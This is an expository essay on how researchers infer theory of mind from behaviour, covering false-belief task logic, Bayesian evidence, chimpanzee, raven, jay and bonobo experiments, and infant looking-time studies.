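# How to tell whether an animal, an infant or a machine represents another's mental states

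## What has to be shown, and why behaviour alone leaves it open

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing, wanting and believing to others, and to use them to predict behaviour. A driver uses it when she slows down because she thinks a pedestrian staring at a phone has probably not noticed her car. Psychologists can study the capacity in adults and older children by asking questions, such as where someone thinks his keys are and where he will look for them. Apes, babies and many artificial agents cannot answer such questions. To find out whether one of them represents what someone else sees or believes, researchers have to infer it from what it chooses, from where it looks and for how long, or from activity recorded inside it.

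Almost any such behaviour has several possible explanations, and experiments on the subject mostly try to distinguish between them. The earliest tested one chimpanzee with a set of photographs.

### Sarah's photographs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because a system of inferences about them can yield predictions. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a decade of experience in laboratory tests. They showed her films of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas that were too high, too far outside the bars, or behind a box, which in one film held heavy cement blocks. The trainer paused each film near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her choice. She chose correctly on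 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block problem.

Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah took the man to want the banana and to know how to get it. They also considered other explanations. She could not simply have matched objects in the film to objects in the photograph, because every object appeared in every film. She might have been completing a familiar sequence by association, which they admitted they could not yet exclude. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would have done.

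Premack and Woodruff called this last possibility empathy. To test it, they made films with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer Keith and an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection, and added photographs of mishaps, such as the actor falling over the box. Sarah chose the good outcome for Keith eight times out of eight and for the other man only twice out of eight. So she was not just choosing what she would do herself, but the result concerns whom she liked. The test most relevant to knowledge used films of a four-year-old girl and a woman facing the same six tasks, to see whether Sarah would expect more mistakes from the child. She picked the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. Premack and Woodruff called this outcome indeterminate, partly because children of about that age can do all six tasks. None of these experiments, then, separates what the actor knew from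 what Sarah knew.

### Why the belief has to be false

In their commentaries on the article, the philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman pointed out this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), they worried that an animal which shares another's knowledge can make the same prediction from its own knowledge, without representing the other's. The remedy was to look for cases in which the two minds differ, such as when the other has a false belief.

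*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains the logic with a story about a chocolate. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket. Anne may or may not move it to a box. An observer watches everything and has to predict where Sally will look. The table gives the predictions of four different observers. One reasons from Sally's belief, one from where the chocolate really is, and one from where Sally first put it. The fourth has no notion of belief and has only learned that people go back to the place where they last faced an object.

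| What happens | Sally's belief | Real location | First location | Where Sally last faced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chocolate stays in the basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Anne moves it while Sally watches | box | box | basket | box |
| Anne moves it while Sally is out | basket | box | basket | basket |

When the chocolate stays put, all four observers are right, and the experimenter learns nothing about how they reached their predictions. When Anne moves it in front of Sally, the observer who goes by the first location is wrong. Predictions from belief and from reality differ only when Anne moves it behind Sally's back. A false-belief task creates this difference by using an agent who is wrong about where something is. It separates belief from reality well, but it can't separate the belief column from the last column, because the two agree in every row.

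In Dennett's own version, in *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), a chimpanzee watches an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in one box, and then watches a character called Sneaky Pete move it to another. Dennett was impressed by the way children at a Punch and Judy show "squeal in anticipatory delight" when Punch goes on punishing a box that Judy is no longer in, and Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016) point out that he did not have questioning in mind. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983, with spoken questions. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the Sally and Anne story in 1985, for children with autism. Four-year-olds tend to pass this version and younger children tend to fail.

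Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, made a similar proposal. He thought it hard to establish whether Sarah believed that the man knew heaters in general have to be plugged in. It would be easier to find out whether she believed that he knew this heater was unplugged, because the experimenter could vary her evidence piece by piece, for example by letting her see someone turn a key while the man is not looking, or sneak a box away behind a screen. He also warned that actions reveal what an agent thinks only on some assumption about what the agent wants, which applies to every later design. An observer who has no idea whether Sally wants the chocolate has no reason to expect her to go to the basket, whatever the observer thinks she believes. That is why most experiments open with familiarization trials, which make the agent's goal plain before anything changes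 what she knows.

A failure on the task is much harder to interpret than a success. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Bloom and German describe a control task that involves no beliefs, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, so their failure on the Sally task may not come from difficulty with beliefs. Older children with autism pass the photograph task but still fail the belief task, which suggests that they have a specific difficulty with beliefs. Bloom and German conclude that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed the belief task, but that a failure would tell us little.

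### What it takes to represent a mental state

Suppose an observer predicts that Sally will go to the basket. Something inside the observer has kept track of Sally as well as the chocolate. To count as a representation of her mental state, it should carry information about what she sees, knows or believes. The observer should also use it to predict her behaviour or respond to her, and it should remain consistent across different cues to the same mental state.

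An internal state carries information about Sally's belief if it varies with that belief while the rest of the scene stays the same. In the last two rows of the table, the chocolate ends up in the same box, and the only difference is whether Sally was there to see it moved. A state that differs between those two cases carries the information. A security camera's recording would also differ, but the camera makes no predictions. The observer must therefore also use the state, which means that if an experimenter changed it and left everything else alone, the observer's expectation about Sally should change too.

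The requirement about cues is the disputed one. Sally might learn where the chocolate is by seeing it, feeling around in the basket or hearing it rattle. An observer that represents her belief should expect the same search in each case. An observer that has only linked a turned head to a later search should fail to predict the search when her head never turns. Cameron Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, compares this to how people recognize cows. They rely on cowish looks, mooing and the smell of manure, so a horse in a good enough costume with a hidden loudspeaker would fool anyone. Nobody concludes that people lack the concept of a cow and have only a concept of cowish looks and moos. Anyone who says that a chimpanzee represents lines of gaze and not seeing needs to explain why the chimpanzee's case is different.

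A test should not require independence from all observable cues, because humans too learn about other minds only through faces, postures and circumstances, and would fail it. But tracking a cue still differs from tracking the mental state it indicates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buckner later proposed testing for this difference by seeing whether an animal can keep recruiting new cues as evidence for the same mental state, with no fixed limit. That seems the best criterion available, and it can be met to different degrees. An observer that copes with two kinds of cue provides some evidence, and one that copes with a dozen, several of them new to it, provides much more. Adopting this criterion is still a choice, though. Buckner concluded in the earlier paper that no experiment, however clever, will settle the argument as long as researchers disagree about what representing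 a mental state amounts to.

The standard is also lower than some people want. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, argue that a creature could track others' beliefs, within limits, without representing them as beliefs. It might instead store a "registration", a relation between an agent, an object and the place where the agent last encountered it. Such a creature would expect Sally to look in the basket. It would predict wrongly when an agent's action depends on how an object appears to her, for instance if Sally mistook one thing for another. A stored registration meets the definition above because it is an internal state that carries information about another's epistemic situation and guides prediction. Many of the disputes over infants and apes are about the further question of whether a creature that has only this understands belief.

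### Four other ways to the right answer

Four rival explanations turn up again and again, in slightly different clothes.

A behaviour rule is a generalization about observable conduct, such as "people go to where they last saw something", that predicts what an agent will do without attributing any mental state to it. Sceptics have a general method for writing such a rule to match nearly any mind-reading hypothesis, which makes behaviour rules the hardest of the four to rule out.

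A low-level explanation attributes the result to attention, memory or the novelty of what the subject sees, in which case the subject may not be predicting the agent's action at all. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls such general-purpose processes "submentalizing" when they produce results credited to theory of mind.

The knowledge–ignorance distinction is the ability to tell an agent who had access to a fact from one who did not. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, call reasoning about what someone knows "factive", because the observer shares that person's view of the facts and never has to consider a false one.

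Chance is the possibility that the subjects had no systematic expectation and the results happened to lean one way. It is the only one of the four possibilities that a larger sample can address by itself.

The knowledge–ignorance distinction differs from the rest of the group because it is already a modest theory of mind. Bloom and German cite a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been absent when it was put there. These children were sensitive to what a parent knew, though they would fail the Sally and Anne test. An observer with only this ability would recognize that Sally does not know where the chocolate is, but would have no particular reason to expect her to go to the basket.

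### How much a result is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

Say that twenty subjects each watch Sally come back, and the experimenter records where each one looks first. Suppose that subjects who attribute a belief to her would look first at the basket 70% of the time (attention wanders, and nobody should expect 100%), and that subjects with no expectation would do so 50% of the time. Fourteen of the twenty look at the basket. Each look at the basket multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 and each look at the box multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, so the ratio is

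(0.7/0.5)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.5)⁶ = 1.4¹⁴ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 5.2.

The data favour belief attribution over chance by about 5.2 to 1, which is moderate evidence. Twelve looks to the basket would still have been a majority, but the ratio would then have been about 0.95, which is no evidence either way.

The calculation depends on the 70% figure. A researcher who predicts only that the rate is above 50%, and treats every value from there to 100% as equally probable beforehand, has to average the probability of the results over all those values. The same fourteen looks then favour the hypothesis by only about 2.5 to 1, because a vaguer prediction gains less support when it comes true. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, whether or not it involves averaging.

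Subjects who follow the behaviour rule, expecting people to return to where they last faced an object, would also look at the basket. If they too do so 70% of the time, the fourteen looks favour the rule over chance by the same 5.2 to 1, and the ratio between belief and the rule is exactly 1. Testing ten times as many subjects does not separate the two explanations. With 140 looks out of 200, each beats chance by about 14 million to 1, but the ratio between them is still 1.

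Testing more subjects can separate belief attribution from the rule only if the two predict different behaviour. Suppose Anne moves the chocolate while Sally is out, and Sally hears it rattle in the box on her way back in. Sally now believes it is in the box, but the rule still predicts that she will search the basket, where she last faced it. If belief attribution predicts that 70% of subjects will look first at the box and the rule predicts 30%, then 14 out of 20 subjects looking there first would favour belief attribution by nearly 880 to 1.

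A defender of the rule can amend it to "people go to where they last faced or heard a thing". The amended rule fits the new result as well as the belief hypothesis does, so the ratio for those data returns to 1. But the amendment was made after the result, and the next new cue will require another. The argument over simplicity begins with whether such amendments should count against the rule.

### Morgan's canon

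In Bayesian terms, the odds after an experiment are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Each side therefore tries to show that its explanation was more plausible to start with. Sceptics about animal minds have usually relied on Morgan's canon, the Victorian psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's advice not to explain behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would account for it. On this view, researchers should prefer a behaviour rule whenever it explains the results as well as the representation of mental states does.

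Several philosophers deny that behaviour-reading explanations should be preferred automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Simon Fitzpatrick on how hard it is to justify the claim that behaviour-reading is always the more economical account, especially when it needs many separate rules that have no independent evidence. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers counted at least nine rules that one leading sceptical account needed to cover the chimpanzee experiments of its day. A single capacity to represent what others see might cover all those experiments. Bennett made much the same argument in 1978, when he said that crediting the chimpanzee Sarah with beliefs about beliefs would be justified if her inference would be fairly simple with them but extremely complex without them.

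Both sides appeal to simplicity but mean different things by it. For the sceptic, the simpler hypothesis posits a less sophisticated process, while for the opponent it makes fewer independent assumptions. The encyclopedia lists Elliott Sober and Mike Dacey among those who want the field to rethink its ideas about parsimony, and notes that the variety of measures in use has led people to talk past one another a great deal. The encyclopedia also cites Sober's worry about bias, that refusing to explain similar behaviour by similar causes can be as much of an error as seeing human minds everywhere. This worry applies to chimpanzees because they are our close relatives. Writing elsewhere, Bennett thought the rule that one should expect the "lower" hypothesis to be right might be bad advice about very young humans, and agreed with a colleague that the same could be true of chimpanzees.

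The critics have the stronger argument. The canon is a useful reminder to consider and control for the mundane explanation before claiming the exciting one. Used as a tie-breaker, it is a prior opinion about which processes a creature is likely to have, and such an opinion needs reasons specific to the creature. For a chimpanzee, some of those reasons come from shared ancestry with humans, and for a human infant, some come from what the child will be able to do three years later. The argument from ancestry does not apply to a trained neural network, and which process is simpler for it depends on how its builders made and trained it.

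## Chimpanzees, jays and ravens that respond to what a rival can see

After Premack and Woodruff's work with Sarah, other researchers tested more directly whether chimpanzees understand what someone else can see, and many of the results were discouraging. When chimpanzees could beg from either of two people, they preferred one who faced them to one who had her back to them, but they begged indiscriminately when one of the two had a bucket over his head. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (conspecifics are members of the same species), Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) suspected that the problem was the test situation, which relied on a human who communicated helpfully about food. Chimpanzees rarely help each other to food that one of them could keep. They compete for it, so the researchers designed experiments around competition.

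### Hidden food and a dominant rival

In the first of these experiments, *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues placed a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Dominant animals took almost all the food they could easily see and reach. In the key trials, one piece lay in the open and the other behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinate got a short head start, so she had to choose before she could see where her rival was going. Subordinates took the hidden piece more often than the visible one. Call (2001) adds in *Chimpanzee social cognition* that this preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, even though these chimpanzees had never encountered a transparent barrier while competing with one another.

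Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the result with seven chimpanzees. They argued that the relevant measure is which piece of food the subordinate reaches for first, rather than which piece she ends up with, because a dominant animal grabs the food in the open and often leaves only the hidden piece. In their closest repeat of the original test, subordinates again ended up with more of the hidden food, but they tended to reach for it first in only four of the 19 pairs. They tended to reach first for the visible piece in eight pairs and showed no clear preference in the other seven. In later experiments in the series, even the animals with some tendency to approach hidden food did not distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from barriers that did not.

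The repeat used a smaller room than the original and placed the pieces of food closer together, because a preprint had given the wrong distance. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, later found the preference for hidden food again, but reported that it depended critically on the space where the animals competed. The preference therefore seems real but easily lost.

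### What the rival saw a moment ago

The 2001 experiments tested whether a subordinate keeps track of what her rival has seen earlier. The researchers put two opaque cloth bags in the middle of three adjoining cages, two metres from the subordinate's door and one metre from the dominant's. An experimenter used a long pole to place one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of a bag, where the dominant could not see it from her door. The subordinate always watched through a gap under her door, and could see whether the dominant's door was open.

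In the "uninformed" condition, the dominant's door stayed shut while the experimenter hid the fruit. In the "misinformed" condition, the dominant watched the hiding, but her door closed before the experimenter moved the fruit to the other bag. Each condition had a control in which the dominant saw everything. The dominant's door was always shut when the subordinate made her choice, so the subordinate faced the same scene in every condition. The door opened only once the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, or after 30 seconds if she stayed put.

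Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings of 16 trials each. They obtained more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching control for each. In each comparison, eight of the nine differed in the predicted direction and the ninth showed no difference. If both directions were equally likely, all eight would differ in the predicted direction once in 256 times.

But Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's objection applies here too. A dominant who knows where the fruit is can go straight to it, while one who doesn't has to search, so a subordinate who behaved identically in both conditions would still get more fruit when her rival was ignorant. Whether the subordinate set out for the fruit at all is better evidence. Subordinates held back significantly more often when the dominant had watched the hiding than when the dominant's door had stayed shut, and on some trials they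 sat in their own cage for the full 30 seconds. In the misinformed comparison, six of the seven animals that showed a difference also held back more in the control, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.109).

Hare and colleagues also considered whether a dominant peering under her door might have frightened the subordinate away from the fruit. They argued against this explanation because the dominant also peered in during the misinformed condition, yet the subordinate obtained more fruit there than in the control. But that argument uses the weaker measure. On the better measure, only the uninformed comparison is statistically significant, and intimidation can explain it.

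In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the dominant who had watched the fruit being hidden with another who had not. Subordinates obtained more fruit against the newcomer, which suggests that they kept track of who had seen what. Five subordinates held back more often against the original rival and one held back more often against the newcomer, but this difference was not significant either. When the researchers hid two pieces and let the dominant see only one location, subordinates showed no preference between them. By then many of the dominants had learned to follow the subordinate to whichever bag she approached, so what they had seen no longer mattered much. Hare and colleagues attributed the lack of preference to this strategy and the weakened competition, but added that two hidden objects might be too many for a chimpanzee to track.

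The misinformed condition resembles the Sally and Anne story, since the dominant has seen the fruit put in a place where it no longer is. But the subordinate only has to recognize that her rival doesn't know which bag is the right one, without expecting the rival to search the wrong one. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) made the same distinction in the title of a follow-up, *Chimpanzees know what others know but not what they believe*. At most, then, the competition experiments are evidence that chimpanzees distinguish knowledge from ignorance in others.

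### The logical problem

Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, and later Derek Penn and Povinelli, argued that experiments of this kind could not show even that much. Their argument became known as the logical problem. It runs as follows:

1. No animal can observe another's seeing. To conclude that a rival sees the fruit, a chimpanzee must first detect something observable, such as a face turned towards the fruit with nothing in the way.
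2. That observable cue is itself a good guide to what the rival will do. Dominant chimpanzees tend to take food that they have faced.
3. A chimpanzee could therefore go straight from the cue to the prediction, using a learned or inherited rule.
4. A chimpanzee that attributes seeing starts from the same cue and reaches the same prediction, with one extra step in between.
5. The two animals behave alike, so their behaviour cannot show whether the extra step took place.

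One rule covers most of the results from 2000 and 2001: avoid food in a place that this particular rival has faced with a clear line to it. The rule covers the transparent barrier because the line through it is clear, the misinformed condition because the dominant never faced the fruit in its new place, and the switched rival because the newcomer had never faced the food. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) cites a version of this rule from Povinelli and Vonk as the "evil eyes hypothesis".

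The philosopher Marta Halina replied in 2015 that the logical problem is the theoretician's dilemma, an old puzzle about science in general rather than mind-reading in particular. Scientists introduce unobservable things to connect one observation with another. If the connection holds, a law could link the observations directly, so the unobservable thing seems unnecessary. The same reasoning would rule out hunger as an explanation, since a law could link an animal's going without food directly to its eating afterwards. It would also rule out the sceptics' rule, since nobody can observe a rule inside a chimpanzee.

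Hunger is useful for explaining behaviour because it connects many causes with many effects. A hungry rat eats more, works harder for food and puts up with a worse taste. Andrew Whiten proposed treating mental-state attribution in the same way, as an "intervening variable" between what an animal perceives and what it does. Suppose that there are five signs that a rival has seen some food and four useful responses. Linking each sign to each response separately would take twenty rules. If all the signs feed into one internal state that drives all the responses, nine links are enough. When a sixth sign is added, an animal with the shared state needs only one new link, after which all four responses should appear together, whereas an animal with separate rules has to learn four. The argument about economy therefore has a testable consequence, which fits Buckner's proposal to see whether animals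 can keep adding new cues.

Robert Lurz, another philosopher, takes the logical problem more seriously but thinks a better experiment can solve it. He looks for cases where tracking a rival's line of gaze and understanding how things look to the rival lead to different predictions, such as when an object looks to the rival like something it is not.

Halina is right about the general argument, and the usual remedy is to find new situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. As Call and Tomasello (2008) point out, behaviour rules work when the same or a very similar situation recurs, whereas an animal that understands what another is trying to do can also cope with an unfamiliar one. But the sceptics have a sound objection to the experiments of 2000 and 2001. Those chimpanzees were mostly adults from groups with a hierarchy. They had had years to learn what happens to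 food that a dominant has faced, and only the transparent barrier was new to them.

Hare and colleagues did not claim that chimpanzees have a humanlike theory of mind. They suggested that a subordinate might "rewind the tape" and act as if her rival were watching the food being hidden now. Call similarly argued that chimpanzees can have a general notion of others' seeing, and use it to solve new problems, without any insight into what seeing is like for the other animal. Under the definition used here, such a notion counts as a representation of a mental state.

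### The goggles test

Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that would avoid this problem in 1998, before the competition experiments, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. An animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same except for the colour of their rims, and finds that it can see through only one pair. Two people then put on the goggles, which hide their eyes, and the animal can beg from either person. It has never watched anyone else wearing the goggles, so it can't have learned a rule linking rim colour to other people's behaviour. If it begs from the person who can see, it must be applying its own experience to someone else.

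Few researchers have run the test. Vonk and Povinelli tested chimpanzees using buckets with either see-through or opaque visors and got negative results. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks got positive results from 18-month-old infants, who followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more if they had experienced a see-through blindfold than if they had experienced an opaque one.

Karg and colleagues first adapted the infant study for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, with masks shaped like hand mirrors. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes learning that a mask of one colour was opaque, and on another day learned that a mask of the other colour was see-through. An experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards one of two targets. The chimpanzees looked at that target on about 60% of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees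 may follow a turned head too automatically for this response to reveal what they think the other person sees.

In their second experiment, chimpanzees competed with an experimenter for food. A chimpanzee could steal food from one of two boxes while the experimenter sat on the far side, ready to pull the food away if she saw a hand inside. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid made of fly screen. The chimpanzee could see through the screen when the lids were raised. When they were closed, both lids looked opaque from where the chimpanzee stood, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. Eighteen chimpanzees each had 24 trials in this condition, 24 with a plainly transparent lid in place of the screen, and 24 in a control in which the experimenter left the room before they chose.

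The chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time when the experimenter was present, and at about the chance rate when she was gone. The difference from the control was significant for the screen (P = 0.01) and for the transparent lid (P = 0.04). The experimenter looked down between the boxes, so her gaze did not indicate either one. Performance did not improve from the first session to the second, which is evidence against the chimpanzees having learned during testing to choose the opaque box.

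An effect of six percentage points is small, and the individual scores make it look less convincing. Ten of the 18 chimpanzees scored above half with the screen, compared with the seven or eight expected from guessing alone. Ten also did so with the transparent lid, but only six did so in both conditions. If one ability produced both results, the same chimpanzees should tend to do well in both conditions, and they hardly did. Individual scores based on 24 trials are noisy, so this does not refute Karg and colleagues, but it is a reason to run a larger replication. Researchers later applied the same logic to apes' anticipatory gaze, using an agent who was mistaken.

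Even a strong result would be open to an objection that Gergely Csibra, Lurz and Josef Perner have raised against the goggles test. The chimpanzee may learn that the lid with the green frame lets a line of sight through, and combine this with a rule about avoiding food that has a clear line to a rival. It would then understand seeing as a physical relation between eyes and objects, and not as something that gives the rival a view of the world. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that chimpanzees have a human concept of seeing. But it does little to support the original behaviour rule, which relied on cues that the chimpanzee could perceive at the time or had learned from watching others. On this new account, the chimpanzee uses its own experience to infer a relation between the rival and the food that it cannot currently perceive.

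### Ravens and an open peephole

Ravens hide food in caches and steal from each other's caches. When another raven is watching, they finish hiding food sooner and stay away from caches they have already made. In earlier experiments a competitor was always in view, so the birds might have reacted to its gaze. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tested ravens without a competitor present.

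Researchers used two adjoining rooms with windows between them that could be covered. They first recorded how each raven hid food when the windows were open and it could see another raven next door, and when the windows were covered and it could only hear one. Each cover had a small peephole, which was closed at this stage. Next, each raven learned to watch through an open peephole as a person hid cheese in the other room, and then to go in and find it. One of the ten birds was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. In the test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open, and the other room was empty except for a hidden loudspeaker that played a raven's calls and wingbeats.

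The nine remaining ravens finished their caches faster when the peepholes were open than when they were closed (P = 0.012), and returned less often to improve them (P = 0.024). They still went back to look at their caches as often as before, so the open peephole had not simply frightened them away. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the birds used their own experience of looking through the hole to infer that another raven could be watching. They report no significant difference between the peephole trials and the trials with open windows, but for the time taken to finish a cache, the corrected P value was 0.08 from nine birds, which is poor evidence that the times were the same.

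The raven peephole test is better evidence against a rule about gaze than the chimpanzee experiments, because the ravens had no gaze to follow and had never seen another raven use a peephole. It also introduces the kind of new cue that Buckner's criterion requires. Two simpler explanations remain possible. The ravens may have treated any opening in the wall as dangerous when they could hear another bird, extending what they knew about windows to a smaller hole. Or they may have hurried whenever a peephole was open, whether or not they heard another bird. The researchers tested raven sounds with the peepholes closed, but they did not test an open peephole in silence, which would have directly addressed the second explanation.

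If the ravens had worked out what a competitor could see through a particular hole, they should have hidden their food outside that view. On average they made 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 within it, which is not a significant difference. They seem to have registered that a competitor might be watching without working out what it could see.

### Stress as an explanation for re-hiding food

Western scrub-jays hide food too. In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported that jays that had been watched while hiding food often moved it later, when they were alone. But Bugnyar and colleagues note that the jays had seen the competitor earlier, so a rule based on remembered gaze could explain the result.

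Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk proposed a different explanation in 2012, using a computer simulation of a jay that could not attribute mental states. An onlooker's presence and dominance caused the simulated bird stress, as did failing to recover food, and stress made it want to hide more food. Its memory was imperfect, based on an established model of human memory. The bird re-hid food in much the same way as real jays, depending on whether an onlooker had watched it, how dominant the onlooker was, and how close the food had been to the onlooker. Stress and forgetting accounted for most of these patterns, so sceptics did not need a separate rule for each result, as critics had complained.

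A simulation of this kind shows that a mechanism could produce the behaviour, but not whether it does so in the animal. But van der Vaart and colleagues had made a testable claim, that stress makes jays hide more food. James Thom and Clayton tested it the following year. Their jays again preferred to move food they had hidden while being watched, but the researchers found no evidence that stress increased hiding. The ravens' behaviour also counts against the stress account. Bugnyar and colleagues say that, on this account, birds should hide more food and make more return visits when observed, but they found the opposite. Stress therefore looks like a poor explanation for either species, although the birds could still be following a rule about who was present when they hid the food.

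### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

Fear and rivalry are less of a worry when the subject gains by helping. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye tested three bonobos with a human partner. A second person hid a treat under one of three cups while the bonobo watched. The partner either watched too or had a barrier blocking their view, and the bonobo got the treat if the partner found it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup sooner and more often when the partner had not seen the treat being hidden. O'Neill's two-year-olds similarly pointed more for a parent who had been out of the room.

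The result makes it hard to argue that apes respond to what others have seen only when they compete. A rule of avoiding food that a dominant animal has faced would not lead a bonobo to point, and there was no rival to cause stress. The result also weakens the idea that cooperating with humans is too unnatural for apes, although three bonobos with long experience of people may not represent the species.

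A behaviour rule can still explain the pointing, since the bonobos might have learned to point whenever something stood between a person and the cups during the hiding. To test this, the experimenters could adapt Heyes's idea by letting the bonobos look through a screen that seems solid from the other side, then putting it in front of the partner. A bonobo following the rule would point as often as it does with a real barrier, while one that inferred from its own experience that the partner could see through the screen would point less. The original result also shows at most that bonobos distinguish knowledge from ignorance, because the partner never had a false belief about where the treat was.

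## Fifteen-month-olds who look longer at an unexpected search

Onishi and Baillargeon claimed in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005) that human infants can do more than tell knowledge from ignorance, although they are years too young to say where Sally will look.

Onishi and Baillargeon used the violation-of-expectation method, in which researchers treat an infant's longer looking at one of two outcomes as a sign that the infant found it unexpected. Researchers had already used the method to study infants' understanding of goals. In one experiment, infants watched an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys. After the toys swapped places, infants looked longer if she reached for the other toy than if she reached for the same toy in its new position. Onishi and Baillargeon wanted to know whether infants also take account of where the actor thinks a toy is.

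### A toy watermelon and two boxes

The infants watched a small stage that held a green box and a yellow box. Fringes covered the boxes' openings, which faced each other. In the first of three familiarization trials, an actor opened doors in the back wall, played with a toy slice of watermelon and hid it in the green box. In the other two, she opened the doors and reached into the green box, as though to get the toy. Each infant then saw one of four events, which gave the actor a true or a false belief.

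| Condition | What the infant sees | What the actor sees | Where the toy is | Where the actor should think it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | The yellow box slides towards the green box and back | Everything | green | green |
| True belief, yellow | The toy moves from green to yellow | Everything | yellow | yellow |
| False belief, green | The toy moves from green to yellow | Nothing | yellow | green |
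| False belief, yellow | The toy moves to yellow, then back to green | Only the first move | green | yellow |

In the test trial, the actor opened the doors, reached into one of the boxes and kept her hand there while the experimenters timed how long the infant looked. The 56 infants were 15 months and 7 days old on average. Each saw one of the four events and one of the two reaches, so there were eight groups of seven.

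In all four conditions, infants looked longer when the actor reached into the box where she should not have expected to find the toy. If infants had no such tendency, a pattern this strong would appear less than once in 10,000 experiments. Onishi and Baillargeon's statistic (F = 31.24) corresponds to a very large difference between the two kinds of reach, about 1.5 standard deviations. But small experiments that find a clear effect tend to overestimate its size, and the researchers also excluded four infants for looking unusually long.

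The third condition is the Sally and Anne story with a toy watermelon. Together, the four conditions rule out several simple strategies. If infants had expected the actor to go wherever the toy was, their looking times would have been reversed in both false-belief conditions. If they had expected her to repeat her earlier reaches, they would have looked longer at the yellow reach in every condition. In the first condition, the actor had just watched the yellow box move, but infants did not seem to expect her to reach into it.

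Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds have a representational theory of mind, at least in a rudimentary and implicit form. In *Which Penguin Is This?* (2009), Scott and Baillargeon argue that three-year-olds can represent Sally's belief but fail the spoken task because they must also use that belief to choose an answer, and hold back the answer based on their own knowledge of where the object is. They acknowledge that young children typically perform at chance even when Anne takes the object away altogether, which leaves little to hold back, and suggest that choosing an answer while keeping track of the belief is too much for a young child. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any failure on a spoken task could then be attributed to difficulty with answering.

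### Where people last saw things

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman proposed two other explanations in a commentary in the same issue. One was the behaviour rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They continued the argument in *Do infants really understand false belief?* (2005), a reply to Alan Leslie.

The other explanation was that infants associate the actor, the toy and a place. On this account, infants remember the last combination of the three that they saw, and a new combination takes longer to process. In the third condition, for example, they last saw the actor and the toy together at the green box, so her reach into the yellow box is a new combination. The same reasoning fits the results in the other three conditions and does not require the infants to have predicted anything.

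Onishi and Baillargeon had anticipated the behaviour rule, and pointed out that an infant who uses it must keep track of what the actor saw, separately from what the infant saw, and use this to predict her behaviour. By the definition used here, an infant who does all this represents a mental state, even if that state is only what somebody has seen. The rule is an alternative explanation only if it refers to where a person's face was pointing when the toy disappeared, rather than to what the person saw.

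They gave two reasons for preferring their own interpretation. First, they assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. Second, they cited evidence that infants can predict where an actor will search even if she never saw the toy disappear and has to infer where it is. Later experiments added more such cases.

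In one experiment described by Scott and Baillargeon, infants of 14 and a half months learned that an agent preferred a doll with blue pigtails to a toy skunk. While she was away, someone hid the doll in a plain box and the skunk in a box with some blue hair sticking out from under the lid. Infants looked longer when the agent came back and reached for the plain box, as if they expected the hair to mislead her. If she had watched the toys being hidden, they looked longer when she reached for the box with the hair.

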